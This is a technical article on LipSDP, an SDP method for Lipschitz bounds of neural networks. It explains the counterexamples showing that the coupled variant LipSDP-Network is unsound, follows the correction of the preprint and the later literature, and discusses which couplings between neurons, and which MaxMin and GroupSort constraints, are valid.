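The proof begins with a function $\varphi$ that is slope-restricted on $[\alpha,\beta]$ and satisfies $\varphi(0)=0$. For any vector $x$, the points $(x_1,\varphi(x_1)),\dots,(x_n,\varphi(x_n))$ all lie on the graph of $\varphi$, and so does the origin. The chord between any two of these points has a slope in $[\alpha,\beta]$, which gives one quadratic inequality for each pair of neurons and one for each neuron paired with the origin. Adding them up with the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\lambda_{ii}$ yields

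$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\\phi(x)\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta\,T&(\alpha+\beta)\,T\\(\alpha+\beta)\,T&-2T\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\\phi(x)\end{pmatrix}\ge0 .$$

This auxiliary lemma is correct, and is a slight variation of a result that Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas had proved for their safety verification method. But it concerns the inputs and outputs at a single vector $x$, while a Lipschitz bound requires a statement about the differences between two vectors.

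To get from one to the other, the proof shifts the activation function. For a fixed number $z$, let

$$\tilde\varphi_z(\delta)=\varphi(z+\delta)-\varphi(z).$$

The graph of $\tilde\varphi_z$ is the graph of $\varphi$, moved so that its point at $z$ lies at the origin. Moving a graph does not change the slopes of its chords, so this step is also correct in concluding that $\tilde\varphi_z$ is slope-restricted on the same interval and that $\tilde\varphi_z(0)=0$.

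Now take two vectors $x$ and $y$ and let $\delta=y-x$. The change in the neurons' outputs is

$$\phi(y)-\phi(x)=\bigl(\tilde\varphi_{x_1}(\delta_1),\dots,\tilde\varphi_{x_n}(\delta_n)\bigr).$$

The proof then applies the auxiliary lemma to this vector. This step is invalid because the lemma requires the same function in every coordinate, whereas neuron $i$ has $\tilde\varphi_{x_i}$, a shifted copy of $\varphi$ that depends on $x_i$ and generally differs between neurons. The points $(\delta_i,\tilde\varphi_{x_i}(\delta_i))$ and $(\delta_j,\tilde\varphi_{x_j}(\delta_j))$ can therefore lie on two different graphs, so the slope of the line between them need not lie in $[\alpha,\beta]$.

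The inequalities for single neurons still hold, because each compares a point on one shifted graph with the origin, which lies on all of the shifted graphs. The argument is therefore valid if every $\lambda_{ij}$ with $i\ne j$ is zero, which leaves the diagonal matrices used in LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer.

The false inequality does not fail only in rare cases. Suppose the inputs of neurons $i$ and $j$ both change by $h$. For $T=(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$, the quadratic form is then

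$$-2(\Delta\varphi_i-\Delta\varphi_j)^2 ,$$

whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. It is negative unless both outputs change by the same amount. For the lemma to hold, a change of $h$ in the input would have to produce the same change in the output from every starting point. Among slope-restricted functions, only straight lines have this property, so the lemma fails for every nonlinear activation function.

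Adding weight to the diagonal of $T$ does not help with ReLU. Let the input of neuron $i$ rise from 0 to 1 and the inputs of all other neurons rise from $-1$ to 0. Neuron $i$ has slope 1 and the others have slope 0, so all the single-neuron terms are zero. Each pair that includes neuron $i$ contributes $-2\lambda_{ij}$, and all other pairs contribute nothing. If $T$ couples neuron $i$ to any other neuron, the total is negative.

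### The ReLU counterexample

Patricia Pauli, Anne Koch, Julian Berberich, Paul Kohler and Frank Allgöwer found the error and published two counterexamples in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, a 2020 preprint. One disproves the lemma and the other shows that the resulting bound can be wrong.

The counterexample to the lemma uses two ReLU neurons and the multiplier matrix

$$T=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

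Let $x=(0,1)$ and $y=(-1.5,0)$. ReLU maps $x$ to $(0,1)$ and $y$ to $(0,0)$, so the differences are

$$x-y=(1.5,\,1),\qquad\phi(x)-\phi(y)=(0,\,1).$$

The first neuron's input changes by 0.5 more than the second's, but its output changes by 1 less. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, the quadratic form is

$$2\cdot(1.5-1)\cdot(0-1)-2\cdot(0-1)^2=-1-2=-3 .$$

The preprint gives the value as $-2$. That would be correct for $y=(-1,0)$, and either value disproves the lemma because both are negative.

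The variant fails because the two neurons have different functions when changes are measured from $x$. The first has $\max(0,\delta)$ and the second has $\max(-1,\delta)$. The input changes from $x$ to $y$ are $-1.5$ and $-1$, which give the point $(-1.5,0)$ on the first graph and $(-1,-1)$ on the second. The line between these points has slope $-2$, although every chord of either graph has a slope between 0 and 1.

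### A certificate for any positive number

A false lemma need not make the final bound wrong, because a network may never produce the input changes that violate it. The opposing-pair network does produce them. Its weights are $W_0=(-1,-1)^\top$ and $W_1=(-1\ \ 1)$, and LipSDP-Neuron gives it a bound of 1. Pauli and colleagues use the same $T$ as in the ReLU example. For these weights,

$$TW_0=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1^\top W_1=T ,$$

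and the matrix of Theorem 1 becomes

$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{pmatrix}-\rho&0\\0&W_1^\top W_1-2T\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\rho&0\\0&-T\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $T$ is positive semidefinite, $M(\rho,T)$ is negative semidefinite for every $\rho>0$. If the original theorem were true, every positive number would be an upper bound on the function's Lipschitz constant, so the function would be constant. Its Lipschitz constant is actually about 0.93.

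Pauli and colleagues estimate the network's Lipschitz constant as about 1, because the network closely follows a cosine, whose steepest slope is 1. With ReLU in place of tanh, the constant is exactly 1, because the network's output is 1.5 for all inputs below $-1$, falls in a straight line to $-0.5$ at 1 and stays there. The matrix inequality is the same as before, so LipSDP-Network again certifies every positive number as an upper bound on the constant.

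The two neurons always receive the same input change, so the quadratic form for this $T$ is $-2(\Delta\varphi_1-\Delta\varphi_2)^2$. The network's output is the difference between the two neurons' outputs plus a constant, which means that

$$q=-2\,(f(x)-f(y))^2 .$$

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on $q\ge0$. Here that amounts to assuming that $f(x)=f(y)$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$, so the theorem certifies that $f$ is constant. But for the inputs $-2$ and $0$, $q$ is about $-3.33$.

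This assumption can look harmless because the inequality holds when both neurons have the same bias. Their inputs are then always equal and their shifted functions coincide. The answer is also correct in this case, because the two neurons cancel and the network is constant. But the SDP does not contain the biases, so its bound has to hold for all of them. Biases of $-1$ and 1 separate the neurons' inputs by 2, which is enough to make the answer wrong.

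Smaller amounts of coupling give less obviously wrong answers. Let $T=tI+\mu\,(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$. With $a$ as the input change and $u$ and $v$ as the changes in the neurons' outputs, the quadratic form of $M$ is

$$-(\rho-t)\,a^2-t\,(a+u+v)^2+(1-t-2\mu)\,(u-v)^2 .$$

It is nonpositive everywhere exactly when $t\ge1-2\mu$ and $\rho\ge t$. The smallest possible $\rho$ is therefore $1-2\mu$ for coupling weights $\mu$ up to $\tfrac12$, and 0 beyond that:

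| Coupling weight $\mu$ | Smallest $\rho$ | Returned value $\sqrt\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With $\mu=0.05$, the returned value of 0.95 happens to exceed the true constant of 0.93, but the same certificate would be false for biases farther apart, which bring the true constant close to 1. With $\mu=0.1$, the returned value is 0.89, which is too small, but someone who knew only that LipSDP-Neuron gives 1 could easily mistake it for a better bound. A solver free to choose $\mu$ would lower the returned value all the way to 0.

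### What the 2019 experiments show

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bound with all pairs included almost coincided with what they called the naive lower bound on the Lipschitz constant,

$$\|W_\ell W_{\ell-1}\cdots W_0\| ,$$

which is the gain of the network when every activation function has slope 1. If an upper bound and a lower bound nearly meet, the true value must lie in the narrow gap between them. The observation therefore looked like strong evidence that LipSDP-Network was almost exact.

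It is no longer evidence of that, because LipSDP-Network does not give an upper bound. Nor could the comparison have revealed the error. Suppose the slopes lie in $[0,1]$, and take changes that pass through the network with every slope equal to 1, so that $\Delta_k=W_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1}$. The changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs are then the same vector $u$, and the constraint's quadratic form is

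$$2u^\top Tu-2u^\top Tu=0$$

for every symmetric $T$, whether the constraint is valid or not. The matrix inequality therefore requires $\rho\,\|\Delta_0\|^2\ge\|W_\ell\cdots W_0\Delta_0\|^2$, so $\sqrt\rho$ can never fall below the naive lower bound. Because the coupled variant also includes all diagonal matrices, its value always lies between the naive lower bound and the LipSDP-Neuron bound. A value close to the lower end shows only that the solver had nearly reached the smallest number it could return.

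In the opposing-pair network, $W_1W_0=1-1=0$, so the naive lower bound is 0. LipSDP-Network also gives 0, but the true constant is 0.93.

Such agreement also occurs in a wider class of networks. With one hidden layer and $T=W_1^\top W_1$, the quadratic form of $M$ at an input change $a$ and a hidden-layer change $u$ is

$$-\rho\,\|a\|^2+\|W_1W_0a\|^2-\|W_1W_0a-W_1u\|^2 ,$$

which is nonpositive everywhere exactly when $\sqrt\rho\ge\|W_1W_0\|$. Whenever $W_1^\top W_1$ belongs to the set allowed by the original lemma, LipSDP-Network therefore returns the naive lower bound exactly. This is the Lipschitz constant the network would have if its activation functions were removed. For the opposing-pair network, $W_1^\top W_1$ is precisely the $T$ of the counterexample.

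The comparison is also flawed because the naive lower bound can exceed the true constant. In the earlier example of $d$ tanh neurons with a single input, it is $d$, even when the biases are so far apart that the true constant is barely above 1. No sound method that uses only the weights and the slope interval $[0,1]$ can give a bound smaller than the naive lower bound, since such a method must allow for all slopes being 1. A sound bound that matched it would therefore be the best possible from that information, but could still be far above the true constant.

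A second experiment tested LipSDP-Network on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and normally distributed random weights. Fazlyab and colleagues coupled randomly chosen pairs of neurons and plotted the bound and the computation time against the number of pairs. The time grew quadratically, and they concluded that the variant was the most accurate but intractable even for networks of modest size. Only the accuracy claim depends on the lemma. Extra variables in a minimisation can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a falling curve would appear whether or not the extra constraints were valid. Detecting the error would require comparing the returned values with slopes that the network actually reaches, for example by computing its Jacobian at many inputs.

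The error does not affect the main comparison with other methods, on networks that recognise handwritten digits, because Fazlyab and colleagues ran that comparison with LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer.

### A test case that hides the error

The example in Fazlyab and colleagues' published code also does not reveal the problem. For a random network with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons, the documentation lists a Lipschitz bound of 36.482 for both LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Network. A user who ran both might conclude that coupling is harmless, or merely unnecessary.

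This network's weights are all positive, and for such networks LipSDP-Neuron already returns the naive lower bound, $\|W_\ell\cdots W_0\|$. LipSDP-Network cannot go lower, so the two results must agree. They also agree on the diagonal network, where LipSDP-Neuron and the naive lower bound are both 2. Coupling can change the result only when the LipSDP-Neuron bound exceeds the naive lower bound, as it usually does when weights of mixed signs partly cancel.

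The code also includes two reduced forms of LipSDP-Network. One couples randomly selected pairs of neurons, and the other lets the user set the number of decision variables. For an example network with 50 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits, the documentation lists 24.320 with five of the 1,225 possible pairs and 24.365 with five decision variables. It gives no LipSDP-Neuron bound for that network, so it is unclear from these results whether the couplings lowered the value. If a solution uses a positive coupling weight, the theorem does not guarantee that the computed value is an upper bound.

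Checking a certificate requires confirming that $T$ is diagonal and has no negative entries, as well as computing the largest eigenvalue of $M(\rho,T)$. The eigenvalue test is not enough by itself, because the false certificate for the opposing-pair network passes it.

### The correction

Fazlyab and colleagues later corrected their preprint. The statements of the two theorems are unchanged, but $T$ must now be diagonal, and the proof expands the quadratic form directly instead of using shifted functions. They also removed LipSDP-Network, its experiment, and the remark about the naive lower bound. The largest number of decision variables falls from the order of $n^2$ to $n+1$. Inequalities between pairs of neurons now appear only in an appendix, for the case where one of the two inputs is fixed.

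The revision does not mention an error or cite the counterexamples, and it keeps traces of the old version. The abstract still describes gaining accuracy "by capturing the interaction between activation functions of different layers". One figure caption still refers to three methods, although only two remain.

Both versions circulate under the same title. Some PDF copies contain the original text, while ar5iv, a website that converts preprints into web pages, has the corrected one. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check Lemma 1, where only the original's definition of $T$ includes a second sum, with the terms $(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$. The code's documentation had not been corrected as of November 2025. It still offered LipSDP-Network and described it as the most accurate method.

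### How the error spread

The unsound variant also entered later research. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's large matrix inequality into smaller ones to speed up the computation. Three of the paper's six authors had also worked on LipSDP. The paper's multiplier matrix may couple neurons $i$ and $j$ if $i$ and $j$ differ by at most $\tau$, a parameter the user chooses. Setting $\tau=0$ gives LipSDP-Neuron, and the largest possible $\tau$ gives LipSDP-Network.

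In the published conference version, Xue and colleagues state that every choice of $\tau$ gives a valid description of the activation functions. They present $\tau$ as a way to trade computation time for accuracy. They do not cite the counterexamples, which had appeared two years earlier. Their experiments used 50 random networks with two inputs, two outputs, 5 to 50 layers and 10 to 50 neurons per hidden layer. They report that the estimate quickly improves by at least an order of magnitude as $\tau$ increases.

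In a footnote in a later version of the paper, Xue and colleagues explain that they learned of the counterexample after publication, that the original LipSDP claim has since been amended, and that in general only $\tau=0$ certifies the Lipschitz constant. The main text still describes all values of $\tau$ as valid and reports the order-of-magnitude improvement.

That tenfold improvement over LipSDP-Neuron could mean that the LipSDP-Neuron bound is very loose on these networks or that the coupled value is far below the true constant, and the reported values alone can't settle which. The paper's results on faster computation still hold, because splitting the matrix inequality gives an equivalent problem for every $\tau$, whether or not the original inequality certifies a bound. With $\tau=0$, the method is both sound and faster than LipSDP on deep networks.

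More recent papers generally use the corrected form. Syed and Hu define LipSDP with diagonal multipliers only and don't mention a coupled variant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* also uses a diagonal $T$ and notes that this choice avoids the known counterexamples.

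## Which couplings between neurons are valid

LipSDP-Neuron compares one neuron's values at two inputs, which is valid. Comparing two neurons' values at a single input is also valid, but the unsound variant compared the change in one neuron between two inputs with the change in another neuron.

Write $v_i$ for the input to neuron $i$ and $w_i$ for its output during one forward pass, that is, while the network processes one input $x$. For slopes in $[0,1]$, comparing neurons $i$ and $j$ within the pass gives

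$$(w_i-w_j)\bigl((v_i-v_j)-(w_i-w_j)\bigr)\ge0 .$$

This is easy to check for ReLU. The gap $r_i=w_i-v_i$ is never negative, and $w_ir_i=0$ because a ReLU output is either 0 or equal to its input. Multiplying out therefore leaves $w_ir_j+w_jr_i$, which is nonnegative because every factor is.

### A bound for one fixed input

Fazlyab and colleagues use this comparison in an appendix to their revised paper. They fix one input $y$ and look for the smallest $\rho$ such that

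$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x .$$

The network's values at $y$ are now known, and only those at $x$ are unknown. As in the safety verification method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, the constraints involve the values themselves, so the bound depends on the biases. Each pair of neurons has its own nonnegative weight $\lambda_{ij}$, so the number of these weights grows like $n^2$, and 60 neurons need 1,770. The bound holds only for the chosen $y$. That is enough to certify a classifier's answer at one image, but each further image needs its own SDP. Fazlyab and colleagues expected the couplings to tighten the bound and left experiments to future work.

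The opposing-pair network with ReLU shows what a coupling can achieve. Its neurons receive $v_1=-x-1$ and $v_2=1-x$, and its output is $g=w_2-w_1$ plus a constant. Take $y=2$, where both neurons are inactive and $g=0$. The steepest chord from there ends at $x=-1$, where the output has changed by 2 over a distance of 3, so the exact constant for this $y$ is $\tfrac23$. Constraints on single neurons can't certify anything below 1. But the inputs to the two neurons always differ by 2, so the comparison within one pass gives $g(2-g)\ge0$. The outputs never differ by more than 2, however far $x$ moves. With $a=2-x$, the ReLU values satisfy

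$$\tfrac49a^2-g^2=\tfrac23\,g(2-g)+\tfrac89\,w_1(a-w_1)+\bigl(w_2+\tfrac13w_1-\tfrac23a\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the coupling. The second compares neuron 1 with its own value at $y$, and the third is a square. All three are nonnegative, so $|g|\le\tfrac23|a|$, which is the exact answer. (The identity also uses the fact that each ReLU output is 0 or equal to its input.)

For tanh, however, the couplings do not help. The matrix inequality must hold at $x=y$, where both $\|x-y\|$ and $\|f(x)-f(y)\|$ are zero, so the weighted sum of the constraints must be at most zero there. Since none of its terms can be negative, every constraint with a positive weight must equal zero at $y$. A tanh chord between two different points has a slope strictly between 0 and 1, which makes the pair constraint positive, so its weight must be zero. Adding other valid constraints does not change this,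 because they can't be negative at $y$ either. For ReLU, the only usable pairs are those whose chord at $y$ has slope 0 or 1, such as two neurons that are both inactive.

Leaving both inputs free does not help either, because we can choose $x=y$ at any input where two tanh neurons receive different values, and the same argument then rules out their coupling. So comparing neurons within a pass can't tighten a tanh network's bound for all pairs of inputs, unless the neurons always receive the same value.

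Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, solve a related problem that allows more couplings. They fix $y$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and bound the largest output change $\|f(x)-f(y)\|$ over all $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $y$. The bound is a single positive number, so their inequality can have slack at $x=y$, and a coupling may be positive there. Their constraints for ReLU come from multiplying any two of the nonnegative quantities $1$, $w_i$ and $r_i$. They prove that these products cover the pair constraints of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, as the expression $w_ir_j+w_jr_i$ suggests. They call the largest output change a local Lipschitz constant, but it is a length, not a ratio. Dividing it by $\varepsilon$ does not give a Lipschitz bound, because the ratio of output change to input change may be larger for an $x$ closer to $y$.

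### All constraints that hold for every pair of inputs

For a bound that holds everywhere, the constraints must concern differences between two passes. Write $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta w_i$ for the changes in neuron $i$'s input and output. Vahedi Noori and colleagues determined every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLU neurons satisfies. Their answer relies on copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix $C$ is copositive if $z^\top Cz\ge0$ for every vector $z$ without negative entries. This is weaker than being positive semidefinite. For example,

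$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

has the quadratic form $2z_1z_2$, which is nonnegative whenever $z_1$ and $z_2$ are, but negative at $(1,-1)$.

Copositivity appears because ReLU is linear once we know which neurons are active. Record the active neurons of one pass in a diagonal matrix $D_1$, with $1$ for active and $-1$ for inactive, and let $a$ hold the absolute values of the neurons' inputs. The inputs are then $D_1a$ and the outputs $\tfrac12(I+D_1)a$. If the second pass has the pattern $D_2$ and the absolute values $\hat a$, then

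$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta v\\\Delta w\end{pmatrix}=K\begin{pmatrix}a\\\hat a\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}D_1&-D_2\\\tfrac12(I+D_1)&-\tfrac12(I+D_2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the vectors $a$ and $\hat a$ can have any nonnegative entries, a matrix $Q$ defines a valid incremental constraint exactly when $K^\top QK$ is copositive for every choice of $D_1$ and $D_2$. With $n$ neurons, each pass has $2^n$ possible patterns, so there are $4^n$ conditions, each on a matrix of size $2n$. This gives 64 conditions for three neurons and more than a million for ten.

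Each condition is also hard to check, since deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead require the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries, a stricter condition that a semidefinite program can handle. All copositive matrices up to size 4 meet this condition, but at every larger size some do not.

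One can describe the same set through slopes. Each ReLU neuron in a layer can have any chord slope between 0 and 1, whatever its input change and the other neurons' slopes, so $Q$ is valid exactly when

$$\begin{pmatrix}I\\S\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}Q\begin{pmatrix}I\\S\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\quad\text{for every diagonal } S \text{ with entries in } [0,1].$$

This condition no longer depends on ReLU specifically, so every incremental quadratic constraint that holds for a ReLU layer also holds for tanh, and even for a layer that mixes the two. Tanh has no extra constraints of its own, because for very small changes its slopes can be any numbers in $(0,1]$, again independently of one another. Quadratic constraints on differences therefore can't exploit the shared activation function for these functions, although LipSDP-Network was designed to do this.

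Constraints on a single pass are far more specific. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also found the complete set of these constraints and proved that only two functions satisfy them all, ReLU and its mirror image $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. Quadratic forms can't distinguish the two because changing a vector's sign doesn't change the form's value.

The slope description also reduces the number of conditions for a network with one hidden layer. The LipSDP inequality then forces the lower right block of $Q$ to have a nonpositive diagonal, so the quadratic form is concave in each slope separately and has its minimum at a corner. It is therefore enough to check the $2^n$ matrices $S$ whose entries are all 0 or 1. Each check is an ordinary semidefinite condition of size $n$ and does not involve copositivity. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) use such corner conditions for networks with feedback in *Stability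 Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, calling them polytopic bounding multipliers.

### A valid inequality between two neurons

If the complete set contains no information beyond the slope interval, it may seem that it could not improve on LipSDP-Neuron. It can, because the S-procedure misses some consequences of the constraints it combines. Vahedi Noori and colleagues first conjectured that the diagonal constraints were already complete. While studying counterexamples, they found a new inequality for any two neurons:

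$$(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)^2+2\,\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\ge0 .$$

In other words, two outputs can move in opposite directions only if the corresponding inputs have moved apart.

The proof needs only the slope interval $[0,1]$, which means that $\Delta w_i$ never has the opposite sign to $\Delta v_i$ and is never larger in size. Suppose first that $\Delta v_1$ and $\Delta v_2$ do not have opposite signs. Then $\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\ge0$, and both terms are nonnegative. If they do have opposite signs, the product of the outputs is negative or zero but no further from zero than the product of the inputs, so $\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\ge\Delta v_1\Delta v_2$. The left-hand side is then at least

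$$(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)^2+2\,\Delta v_1\Delta v_2=(\Delta v_1)^2+(\Delta v_2)^2\ge0 .$$

This leaves something to spare. With 4 in place of 2, the last step gives $(\Delta v_1+\Delta v_2)^2$, which is still nonnegative, so the sharper inequality

$$(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)^2+4\,\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\ge0$$

holds as well. No number above 4 works, as the changes $\Delta v=\Delta w=(1,-1)$ show.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested their constraints on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two ReLU neurons and one, and two outputs:

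| Constraints in the SDP | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (LipSDP-Neuron) | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal and the new pairwise inequality | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, with copositivity relaxed | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

They also sampled ten million pairs of inputs, and the steepest chord had slope 1.1817. The bound from the complete set is therefore exact here to four decimals, while the published pairwise inequality gives no improvement.

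A simpler network explains both results. In the example, the last hidden neuron only multiplies the bound by a constant. The weight vectors of the first two neurons, scaled by their outgoing weights, have almost the same length and meet at almost exactly 60 degrees. Up to a factor, the example is therefore very close to

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1^\top x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2^\top x),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are unit vectors at 60 degrees. Its possible gradients are $0$, $p_1$, $-p_2$ and $p_1-p_2$. The last three all have length 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

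By symmetry, LipSDP-Neuron can use one multiplier $t$ for both neurons. The matrix inequality then splits into a condition on the sum of the two neurons and one on their difference:

$$\rho\ge\frac{3t}{4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho\ge\frac{t^2}{4(t-1)},\qquad t>1 .$$

The two meet at $t=\tfrac32$, where $\rho=\tfrac98$. The bound is about 1.061, or 6% too large, as in the original example.

Now add the pairwise inequality with a weight $\mu\ge0$, and write $k$ for the factor in front of $\Delta w_1\Delta w_2$. The conditions become

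$$\rho\ge\frac{3t^2}{4t-k\mu}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho\ge\mu+\frac{t^2}{4t-4+k\mu},$$

with both denominators positive. For $k=2$, no choice of $t$ and $\mu$ brings $\rho$ below $\tfrac98$, which agrees with the second row of the table. For $k=4$, the values $t=1.2$ and $\mu=0.2$ already give $\rho=1.1$, and the best choice lowers the bound to about 1.043. In the original example this would correspond to a bound of about 1.23. A valid coupling can thus tighten LipSDP, but here even the sharper inequality closes less than a third of the gap.

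The complete set closes the whole gap, but the reason is less encouraging. If a network has one hidden layer and the rows of $W_0$ are linearly independent, the Lipschitz inequality to be proved is itself a quadratic constraint on the changes in the layer's input and output. The inequality therefore belongs to the complete set whenever it is true, which makes the SDP proof trivial. All the difficulty lies in deciding which matrices belong to the set, which is why the number of conditions grows exponentially.

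### MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder

Some activation functions couple neurons by design. MaxMin takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. GroupSort divides a layer into groups of equal size and sorts each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, up to the order of the outputs. Networks with a prescribed Lipschitz constant often use these functions because, almost everywhere, they only rearrange their inputs and so, unlike ReLU, don't shrink gradients. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, so MaxMin and GroupSort have Lipschitz constant 1. But the slope constraints for separate neurons don't apply to them.

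One way around this is to write MaxMin with two ReLU neurons and a direct connection from the input:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad\min(x_1,x_2)=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* shows that LipSDP gives $\rho=2$ for this network, and hence a bound of $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the chord slopes of the two ReLU neurons. An input change $(\Delta x_1,\Delta x_2)$ then produces the output change

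$$\bigl(s_1\Delta x_1+(1-s_1)\Delta x_2,\ \ s_2\Delta x_1+(1-s_2)\Delta x_2\bigr).$$

LipSDP allows $s_1=s_2=1$, which turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, a vector $\sqrt2$ times as long. This can't happen in MaxMin, because the two neurons receive opposite numbers, so exactly one is active and $s_1+s_2=1$. This relation depends on the biases being zero. With a bias of 10 on both neurons, both would be active whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close together, but LipSDP's matrix inequality would be the same.

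The relation $s_1+s_2=1$ means that MaxMin preserves sums: the larger and the smaller number add up to $x_1+x_2$. GroupSort does the same in every group. The 2024 constraints combine this fact with the Lipschitz constant of 1. Let $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ be the changes in a group's inputs and outputs, and let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of ones. For every $\lambda\ge0$ and every real number $\gamma$,

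$$\lambda\bigl(\|\Delta v\|^2-\|\Delta w\|^2\bigr)+\gamma\bigl((\mathbf 1^\top\Delta v)^2-(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta w)^2\bigr)\ge0 .$$

The second bracket is always zero, so $\gamma$ may have either sign. Products such as $(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta v)(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta w)$ give two more equalities, but adding them did not change the bound in tests on ordinary feed-forward networks. Each group thus has two multipliers. For MaxMin, this is one per neuron, as in LipSDP-Neuron.

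With $T=\lambda I+\gamma\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ for each group, the matrix inequality for one hidden layer splits into two:

$$W_0^\top TW_0\preceq\rho I\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1^\top W_1\preceq T .$$

For MaxMin alone, with both weight matrices equal to the identity, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0$ give $\rho=1$, so the method recovers the correct constant. The multiplier $\gamma$ matters when the weights scale sums and differences by different amounts. Suppose $W_0$ doubles the difference of two numbers and keeps their sum, while $W_1$ doubles the sum and keeps the difference. The product bound is 4, and the method gives the same bound with $\gamma=0$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=\tfrac32$, the matrix $T$ has weight 4 on the sum and 1 on the difference, and the bound falls to 2, the exact constant. This example is the counterpart of the diagonal network. If all groups in a layer share one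 $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ is zero, the method always returns the product bound.

A Householder activation leaves a vector $x$ unchanged if it lies on one side of a plane through the origin and reflects it across the plane if it lies on the other. If $h$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the plane, the reflection is $x\mapsto(I-2hh^\top)x$. It changes only the component along $h$, so $I-hh^\top$ replaces $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ in the constraint. For $h=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the activation is MaxMin and $I-hh^\top$ is half of $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. In groups of more than two neurons, the activation preserves every component perpendicular to $h$, so the constraint would remain valid if each had its own multiplier, but the published version gives them all the same one.

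Vahedi Noori and colleagues found the complete set of quadratic constraints for a single pass through one Householder group, and two semidefinite conditions are enough to describe it. The vectors $x$ and $-x$ lie on opposite sides of the plane and give a quadratic form the same value, so the condition for each side must hold for all vectors, and no copositivity condition is needed. These constraints cover only one pass, but a Lipschitz bound needs incremental constraints, which compare two passes.

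The experiments in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* used MaxMin networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The table gives some of the Euclidean bounds, with the steepest gradient among 200,000 random inputs as a lower bound:

| Hidden layers × neurons | Sampled lower bound | New constraints | MaxMin as ReLU | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
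| 1 × 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 1 × 32 | 34.64 | 38.55 | 40.28 | 42.46 |
| 4 × 32 | 106.35 | 224.53 | 388.0 | 298.41 |
| 7 × 32 | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
| 17 × 32 | 267.32 | 17,432 | – | 73,405 |

Rewriting MaxMin with ReLU often gives a worse bound than the product bound, which needs no SDP. The product bound uses the fact that MaxMin has Lipschitz constant 1, which the rewritten network can't reproduce, and the loss can accumulate from layer to layer. The new constraints beat the product bound in every row. For the two smallest networks, enumerating all possible rearrangements of the neurons gave upper bounds of 22.02 and 37.75, and the SDP bounds are within 3% of these. With 17 hidden layers, the SDP bound is 65 times the sampled value, and the true constant could lie anywhere between them.

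The new constraints miss some of what the ReLU form captures. When the researchers measured input changes by the largest change in any pixel, the ReLU form gave slightly tighter bounds for two networks with one hidden layer: 870.8 versus 885.9 with 64 neurons, and 1,033.1 versus 1,058.8 with 128. Both methods give valid bounds, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

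## How close the bound comes to the true constant

LipSDP-Neuron's bound can exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant because the semidefinite program ignores the biases and because the S-procedure can lose accuracy. To separate the two errors, we need a third number between the true constant and the bound.

### The worst-pattern constant

Suppose we could set every neuron's slope freely in $[\alpha,\beta]$. The largest gain we could produce is the worst-pattern constant

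$$K=\max_{D_1,\dots,D_\ell}\ \|W_\ell D_\ell W_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1W_0\| ,$$

where the $D_k$ are diagonal matrices with entries in $[\alpha,\beta]$. If we vary one slope and hold the others fixed, the matrix changes linearly, so its norm is a convex function of that slope and is largest at an end of the interval. It is therefore enough to try $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each neuron, which leaves $2^n$ patterns for $n$ neurons.

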